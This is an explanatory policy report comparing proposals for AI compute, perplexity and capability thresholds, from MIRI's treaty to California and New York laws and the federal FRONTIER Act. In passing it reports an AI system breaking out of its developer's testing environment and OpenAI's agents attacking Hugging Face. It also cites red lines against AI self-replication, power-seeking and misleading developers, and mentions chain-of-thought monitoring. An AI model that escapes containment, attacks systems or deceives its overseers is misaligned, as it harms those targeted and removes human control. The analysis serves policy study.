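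To stop people from training in secret, the treaty would allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 of these chips perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so a prohibited run would take:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A hidden group of that size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, but it would need five years to reach the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would serve the same purpose through export controls and licences, or through hardware that lets only authorised users run very large clusters.

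The treaty would also prohibit research on more efficient training of general models, because such research would let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying under the compute cap. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

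The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and there is a settled consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carefully continue development.

Scher and colleagues believe that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty would stop anyone from building. Researchers could have excellent results with weaker systems without learning whether their methods work on stronger ones. Even if the conditions for ending the halt were met, no experiment the treaty permits could fully justify ending it.

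### Other caps in the halt camp

Other plans would stop development later. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a cap of 10^25 operations proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. It also lists caps of 10^27 from Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI. Aguirre and Miotti would both regulate runs above 10^25, where Europe's heavier duties begin. At the four- to five-fold yearly growth in compute that Erben and colleagues estimated, developers would take four to five years to get from MIRI's cap to Aguirre's.

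Aguirre and Miotti also limit how fast a developer may compute. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 operations a second, at which a run of 10^27 operations would take about 116 days. Miotti's is 10^19, at which the same run would take more than three years. Since large runs usually last no more than four months, few developers could get far beyond 10^26 operations under Miotti's speed limit, even though the cap on the total is ten times higher.

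A limit on computing speed gives everyone else time to react, because a developer that decided to break the cap on total compute could not do so quickly without also using far more chips than the rules allow.

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A separate treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. They could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, but countries that want a higher cap would also have a regular chance to argue for one.

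### Prohibit first, then decide when to lift the ban

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement contains no compute figure.

The statement reverses the usual burden of proof. It would not allow development to begin until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, whereas most capability thresholds let development continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous.

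On a panel of 100 scientists, 60 might think a proposed system would be safe and 40 that it would be dangerous. The project would go ahead if the law stopped it only when three-quarters of the panel called the system dangerous, but not if the law prohibited it until three-quarters called the system safe. Disagreement among the scientists therefore favours whichever outcome is the legal default.

The halt camp accepts that this could block a safe system, because governments can lift a ban later but can't reverse extinction. The camp also requires public support, so even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be controllable, people could still refuse it because of its effects on jobs or on who holds power.

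Scher and colleagues give further reasons to act before there is clear evidence of danger. Waiting would provide better evidence but make a halt harder to enforce. Their treaty controls training, but once a model capable of causing a catastrophe exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. By then, AI chips will also have spread to more places, and governments may have built secret facilities.

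### International red lines

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also said that no system should seek undue power, or be able to keep misleading its developers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

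Most of these red lines concern what a system can do, so a system could cross one without ever causing harm. The line on seeking power concerns actual behavior, so people might discover a breach only after it has happened.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested examples, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but left the final choice to governments. As of late November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. Such guidelines would fall well short of the enforceable red lines that the call's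 backers wanted.

### Slowing down without a number

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support, and that Sam Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace development.

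The letter asks for the ability to slow AI research but doesn't name a level at which research should slow down, so people can sign it without agreeing on when to use that ability. The Institute for Progress describes the request as high-level enough to cover many different policies.

Amodei's September essay goes further by calling for a slowdown now. But its three steps, as summarised in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, also lack a numerical limit. First, outside evaluators would start work inside the companies. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they could verify compliance.

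People who endorsed the essay may have meant different things by it. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could then still use more powerful models to build even stronger ones, which is a large part of what Amodei wants to slow.

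Anthropic also states in its stock market filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company might write this for legal reasons even if its chief executive fully intends to slow down, but it means outsiders can't treat the essay as a commitment to any particular schedule.

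#### A threshold that moves resources

The Institute for Progress tries to make pacing more specific. It wants experts to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer, help society withstand new dangers, run existing models for more customers, or develop new applications.

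Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips for automated research and 40 percent to serve customers. After crossing a threshold, it might cut the research share to 20 percent, give another 20 percent to safety work and use the remaining 60 percent to serve customers. Its total use of chips would stay the same, and its sales could rise.

This differs from a pause because the company remains busy and profitable. The Institute for Progress thinks capabilities could still improve much faster than today under such a system, as long as the largest jumps didn't come every day. It also suggests that concrete thresholds could help the camps compromise, since some disagree mainly about how much automation is possible. For example, someone who thinks AI will never speed up research tenfold loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

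But the institute hasn't chosen a level, and says it isn't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. Instead, it proposes 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would draw up guidelines for managing rapid progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want such measures to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

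A specific level at which to stop or slow development may be needed soon. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has therefore crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

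### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could use to set common limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests tracking perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number:

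log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would score −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Lower scores are better. The table converts OpenAI's figures back into probabilities, assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
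|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI measured these scores on part of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants or to reason at length.

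Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible condition for going further is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers would then set a new limit and condition.

Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model scoring about 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. He fears that AI research could change as abruptly, and doesn't expect monitoring to improve fast enough to keep up.

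#### Does perplexity solve the problems of compute?

More efficient pretraining weakens a compute cap more than it weakens a perplexity limit. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with a third of the operations, the model falls further below the compute cap, but its perplexity stays about the same. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast a model's perplexity to some extent before training it, so a limit could apply before a dangerous model existed.

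But perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. Zvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its first reasoning models. A perplexity limit would therefore need capability tests alongside it, which Pachocki allows for when he mentions "other measurements".

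Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose one company's software splits text into tokens of four characters on average, and its model scores 0.80 per token, or 0.20 per character. A rival uses tokens of three characters and scores 0.70, which looks better but is worse per character, at 0.23. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text to avoid this problem. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training, and sharing that text widely would make it harder to keep out of training data.

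Choosing a limit on the score would be as uncertain as choosing one for compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki extends a trend to predict important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't claim to know what they will be. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach either, since some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that lowest score, Pachocki expects small improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence, so a difference of 0.02 in the limit could matter a great deal.

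#### How other developers responded

Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Microsoft responded by publishing a score for its own base model. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same test and tokens as OpenAI. Cotra also welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

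Google DeepMind researchers were more doubtful, saying that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Anthropic, which has said it prefers capability evaluations, didn't publish its own scores. Zvi faults the company for not naming a specific alternative, but notes that it has just listed on the stock market and is in a "quiet period" that legally restricts its public statements until 14 December. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit.

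Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters also reported that he hadn't defined the safety milestone or said how to measure it or who would verify it. His post is more specific than the July letter because it names something to measure, but developers who agree with it could still disagree about when to stop and when to start again.

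### Who would gain from a slowdown?

President Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump sees losing the lead as the danger, so a better measure of capability would not by itself persuade him to accept a limit. A test showing that American models had become much more powerful might even strengthen his wish to stay ahead.

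#### Would limits protect the leading companies?

David Bellamy's argument that a freeze would entrench whoever leads today applies well to MIRI's treaty. The treaty would let companies keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 operations, but nobody could train another at that scale, so a newcomer would have to compete with models it was not allowed to match. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry, and unfair competition matters little to someone who expects extinction otherwise.

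A limit set beyond today's best models would have nearly the opposite effect, because the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while everyone else could keep improving. Microsoft, whose published score is behind OpenAI's best, would have time to catch up under a perplexity limit of 0.70. The chance to catch up gives smaller developers a reason to support some limits, although they could still struggle to pay for the tests and monitoring that come with them.

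#### Beijing's objection

China's government also suspects that the rules would favour those already ahead. Alberto reports that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants democratic countries to agree among themselves before approaching authoritarian ones, and the Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend America's lead and strengthen its negotiating position. MIRI's treaty would treat China much more equally. The United States and China would run its executive council together, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Those terms make the treaty easier for Beijing to accept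 but harder for Trump to agree to.

#### How much would China gain if America slowed down?

A ChinaTalk analysis from late 2026 disputes the idea that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and overtake American ones. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't build on American advances. They do this by training on the answers of American models, buying the same specialised training data later at lower prices, and learning which methods are worth trying.

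The estimate of what China gains rests partly on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about:

13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

By this rough measure, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months of their lead but still be ahead.

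Delaying the release of new models might reduce the American lead over China even less. If American companies kept each model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries' best models could stay about the same or even widen. But this would not slow American development, and the public would wait longer for improvements that companies were already using internally.

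These estimates are uncertain because there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from copying. American companies are also trying to prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the protections worked, Chinese companies would fall further behind even without delayed releases, and delaying releases would not slow them down much more.

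The analysis also applies to a slowdown, not a complete stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American companies could probably give up part of their lead without China's agreement, but the halt camp's plans need China to take part.

### What would happen to GPT-6.2 Astra?

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful model to test these plans on, because OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement.

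| Plan | Where the line is | What stops | What would allow a restart | Effect on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | 10^24 operations | Larger training runs and research towards superintelligence | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | Use may continue, but nobody could train a similar model |
| Superintelligence statement | Superintelligence | Its development | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Probably none |
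| Scientists' red lines | Several dangerous abilities and behaviours | Any system that crosses a line | Safeguards alone would not be enough | Possibly over the line on cyberattacks |
| July letter and Amodei's September essay | No level named | Rapid progress in AI capabilities | No specific condition | None until someone sets a limit |
| Institute for Progress | A level of automated research, not yet chosen | The riskiest automated research | Safer ways to automate research | OpenAI might have to use it less for research |
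| OpenAI's perplexity proposal | A score, not yet chosen | Development beyond the limit | Better monitoring of AI behaviour | Probably none, but a successor might cross the limit |
| Trump administration | None | Nothing | Not needed | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra must be far above MIRI's cap, but OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot be certain whether it would exceed the caps of 10^27 proposed by Aguirre and Miotti. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5. A treaty with a cap of 10^27 would first have to make developers disclose compute figures they now keep secret.

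MIRI's treaty would also be less strict on GPT-6.2 Astra than its low cap suggests, because the cap covers new training and OpenAI could keep selling the model from monitored data centres. But if OpenAI's ratings are right, the model may be close to the point where controls on training are no longer enough and the treaty would need the intrusive controls on use that its drafters had hoped to avoid.

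The Institute for Progress's plan could make a model more widely available. If GPT-6.2 Astra's work on AI research crossed a threshold, the plan would give OpenAI a reason to move computing power from its own laboratories to its customers. That would suit someone who fears runaway self-improvement but worry someone whose main concern is hacking, because more people would be using the model.

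## Do the camps split over the number or over what follows from it?

The evidence suggests that the camps split more over what follows from the number than over the number itself. Since 2024, American legislators have attached very different duties to the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's executive order had used first. Opposition mostly shrank when the duties became lighter. None of their bills kept the duties the same and moved the threshold, so it is harder to say how much the number matters.

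### What experts agreed on in 2024

The best survey on the subject is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 experts invited rated their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Not all of them answered every question. Most of the invitations went to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest to outside AI researchers.

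The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56). They also thought that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and that a company should examine a system further before releasing it if the risk is above the threshold (1.49). Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a system crosses a threshold. They did not agree on what else a company should do.

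Experts' opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.97, and it would be 1 if half somewhat agreed and half somewhat disagreed. Opinions varied almost as much, at 0.96, on using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. The first dispute is about what to measure and the second is about the consequence of crossing a threshold, and their standard deviations are too close to rank them.

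Pausing development ranked higher among the possible responses when a system crossed a red line than when it crossed a capability threshold. That is partly true by definition, since safeguards can't make up for crossing a red line. But it also suggests that people who resist a pause at a capability threshold may accept one at a red line.

The survey provides little evidence about the number itself. It included no question about whether to choose 10^25 or 10^26, or about what probability of disaster is acceptable. Almost a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

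Schuett and colleagues also compared people who work for private companies with everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to find systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open-weight models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a system crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
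| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The first row weakens the claim that everyone accepts scrutiny and disagrees only about restriction. Using compute to decide what to examine more closely is about the mildest use anyone has proposed for it, yet the private sector leaned slightly against it. The averages in the table may rest on very few people, though. The private-sector averages are all multiples of one-twelfth and everyone else's are multiples of one thirty-third, as they would be with 12 and 33 respondents.

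The experts did not favor letting either companies or governments set thresholds alone. Having companies alone set them scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements, and having governments alone do so scored −0.42. A compromise in which companies would set thresholds for now and governments would take over later also scored low, at −1.03.

Sector is also a poor guide to camp, since Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang both work in the private sector but belong to different camps. Schuett and colleagues add that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have made respondents more likely to accept them. The survey is from 2024, before AI agents had attacked anyone on their own initiative.

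Alongside the survey, 45 people answered open questions in a public consultation. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds combined with other kinds, three thought compute was enough alone, and four strongly opposed using it. For systems above a threshold, respondents most often proposed continuous monitoring and testing (15 people), then accountability and liability (13) and detailed plans for reducing the risk (10).

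### One threshold and several sets of duties

California's SB 1047 would have attached heavy duties to the 10^26 threshold. Before training a model that exceeded it and cost more than $100 million to train, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if it carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

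Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the threshold when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting.

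Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and also leaves out smaller models. If their omission had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. A law that only requires companies to explain what they are doing is less likely to create a false sense of security than one that promises to keep dangerous models off the market, which may explain why he treated the bills differently. That would still mean he accepted the threshold when it triggered lighter duties.

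SB 53 requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish a report when it releases a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or let the state block a release. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step, but some technology trade groups opposed it.

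New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way, but after the legislature passed it. An early text from the New York State Senate lists what a large developer would have had to do before deploying a frontier model. The version passed in June 2025 also prohibited deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The threshold stayed at 10^26, but the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

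Legislators seem to treat that threshold as standard wording. In Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The FRONTIER Act repeats the passage almost word for word but ends it with "substantial modification".

| Bill | Threshold | Main duties | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
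| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Hinton, Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, reports on models and incidents | Anthropic, and Meta after the signing | Some trade groups |
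| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million in training costs | Safety protocol, incident reports, no deployment at unreasonable risk | AI safety groups | Trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 and $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, incident reports | OpenAI, Anthropic | Advocates of a single federal standard |
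| Utah's HB 286, not passed in 2026 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | A state House committee, without dissent | The White House |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, pending | 10^26, with more duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending | Reports, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency suspensions | Three sponsors from each party | Critics of its limits on state law |

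### Could something else explain the change?

The later laws may have met less resistance because they have revenue tests, which SB 1047 lacked, that spare small companies. This may explain why some investors and startup founders were calmer, although SB 1047 also protected small companies through its cost test. The revenue tests can't explain the reaction of the largest developers, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all had revenue far above $500 million and gained no exemption.

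A stronger alternative is that companies and the White House object to having different rules in each state. The best evidence for this is Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that combined the usual threshold with light duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then failed in the state Senate. If light duties were enough to satisfy the light-touch camp, the White House should have had little reason to fight it.

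Its duties were not trivial, because they included plans to protect children who use chatbots. But the administration was also campaigning against state AI laws in general. It had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and it later asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Industry groups want something similar. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue it projects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

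The same issue divided people over the first draft of the federal bill. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" for that reason. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the suspension. Industry had a different complaint, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

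#### Overriding state law can move the threshold

The dispute over state law is partly about thresholds, although neither side usually puts it that way. Suppose a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $800 million on AI development over the past three years. California requires a company with that much revenue to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because its requirement starts at $1 billion of AI spending. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If that blocked California's rule, the company would no longer need a framework, even though California's law and the bill both have a threshold of 10^26 operations.

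#### Did incidents change people's minds?

The FRONTIER Act also suggests that heavier duties can win support. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model, a power that SB 53 does not include, and three Republicans sponsored it. One of them, Erin Houchin, gave as a reason that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". Rep. Lori Trahan's office published Houchin's statement when the bill was introduced in July.

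That incident can explain some of the urgency but not the whole bill, because the June draft already included audits and licensed verifiers, and OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July. According to a release from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors spent the seven weeks in between narrowing the limits on state law and sharpening the rules on audits and reports. Some Republicans may therefore have accepted heavier duties because they were frightened, and others because the bill would still replace part of the patchwork of state laws. Both reasons favoured the same bill, so their effects are hard to separate.

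#### The midterm elections

The politics changed again in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for giving the government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. When public opinion moves this much, people may support a stricter rule without changing their view of any particular threshold.

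Public opinion and later incidents don't explain the earlier changes, because Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the midterms. These two laws are the best evidence that the consequences of crossing the threshold matter more than the number. In both cases the threshold stayed the same, the restrictions disappeared, and some of the largest developers came to support the bills.

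They are weaker evidence that the number doesn't matter. In 2024, almost no model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so agreeing to that threshold placed little burden on companies. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered many more developers, and some of them might have opposed even a duty to publish a report. But the 10^26 threshold covers more models each year. If resistance doesn't grow as more companies cross it, that will be stronger evidence that the number was never the main problem.

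### Can tiers satisfy more than one camp?

The FRONTIER Act is meant to reduce the conflict by giving different consequences different triggers. The U.S. House text includes three levels of duties for developers, each adding to the one below, and a separate emergency power.

| Who it covers | Trigger | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | A model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
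| Large frontier developers | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developers | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
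| Any frontier developer | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or limits on development, release or internal use |

The surveyed experts would probably approve of several levels. They tended to reject a single compute threshold (−0.53) and a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). But they were much less sure how many levels there should be, and about 14 percent answered "I don't know" when asked whether there should be at least two for compute.

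Tiers help answer the objection that rules crush small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte saying the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". A university that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to report on it but wouldn't need to hire an auditor.

The way a law combines its tests matters as much as the amounts. Because the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but had nothing to sell would remain at the lowest level. It would not need a framework, an audit or a verifier, even if its models were the most capable in the world. If either high revenue or high spending were enough, the law would cover this laboratory. It would also cover companies that earn a lot but spend little on AI,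 if they had trained a model above 10^26 operations. The change would affect few startups, since few of them spend $1 billion in three years.

#### A restriction without a number

Under the bill, a restriction depends on the Commerce Secretary finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crossing 10^26 operations, or a revenue or spending threshold, doesn't restrict anyone. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. "Imminent" means present or impending. The bill specifies how much harm counts but not how probable it must be, so two people who voted for it could disagree about whether the first case meets the standard.

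In return for this flexibility, the bill limits how the Secretary can use the power. Besides the 45-day limit on a first order, it would let a developer demand a hearing where the department would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers would have less protection at first, because courts generally couldn't review a first order until a final one replaced it, so a developer could lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge looked at the reasons.

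Ignoring an order would be expensive. The maximum fine is $10 million a day, so a company that defied a first order for all 45 days could owe:

45 × $10 million = $450 million

People who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by distilling the model into a new one.

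The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could no longer stop a model for that reason with a letter like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5. The official could still try to give a different reason, such as ordinary export control, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

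This design would give the conditional camp most of what it wants, because the government could stop a dangerous model before release or even during development. The light-touch camp would get a short time limit, written reasons and fewer state laws, but it would have to accept a power that people like David Sacks have resisted. The halt camp would get very little, because the power couldn't support a lasting cap on the whole industry. Each order would have to name a developer and its models, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the danger was no longer imminent.

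A gentler compromise is to begin with disclosure and add restrictions once regulators have seen what goes wrong. California and New York have in effect taken this route. Incident reports could show which capabilities actually cause harm, which would help legislators choose a threshold. But the reports would come too late if the first serious incident is irreversible, as some people expect. People who oppose restrictions may also resist a reporting duty if they see it as the first step towards a ban.

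### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and Trahan is now rewriting it. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws with stronger protections than the federal law, an approach known as floor preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

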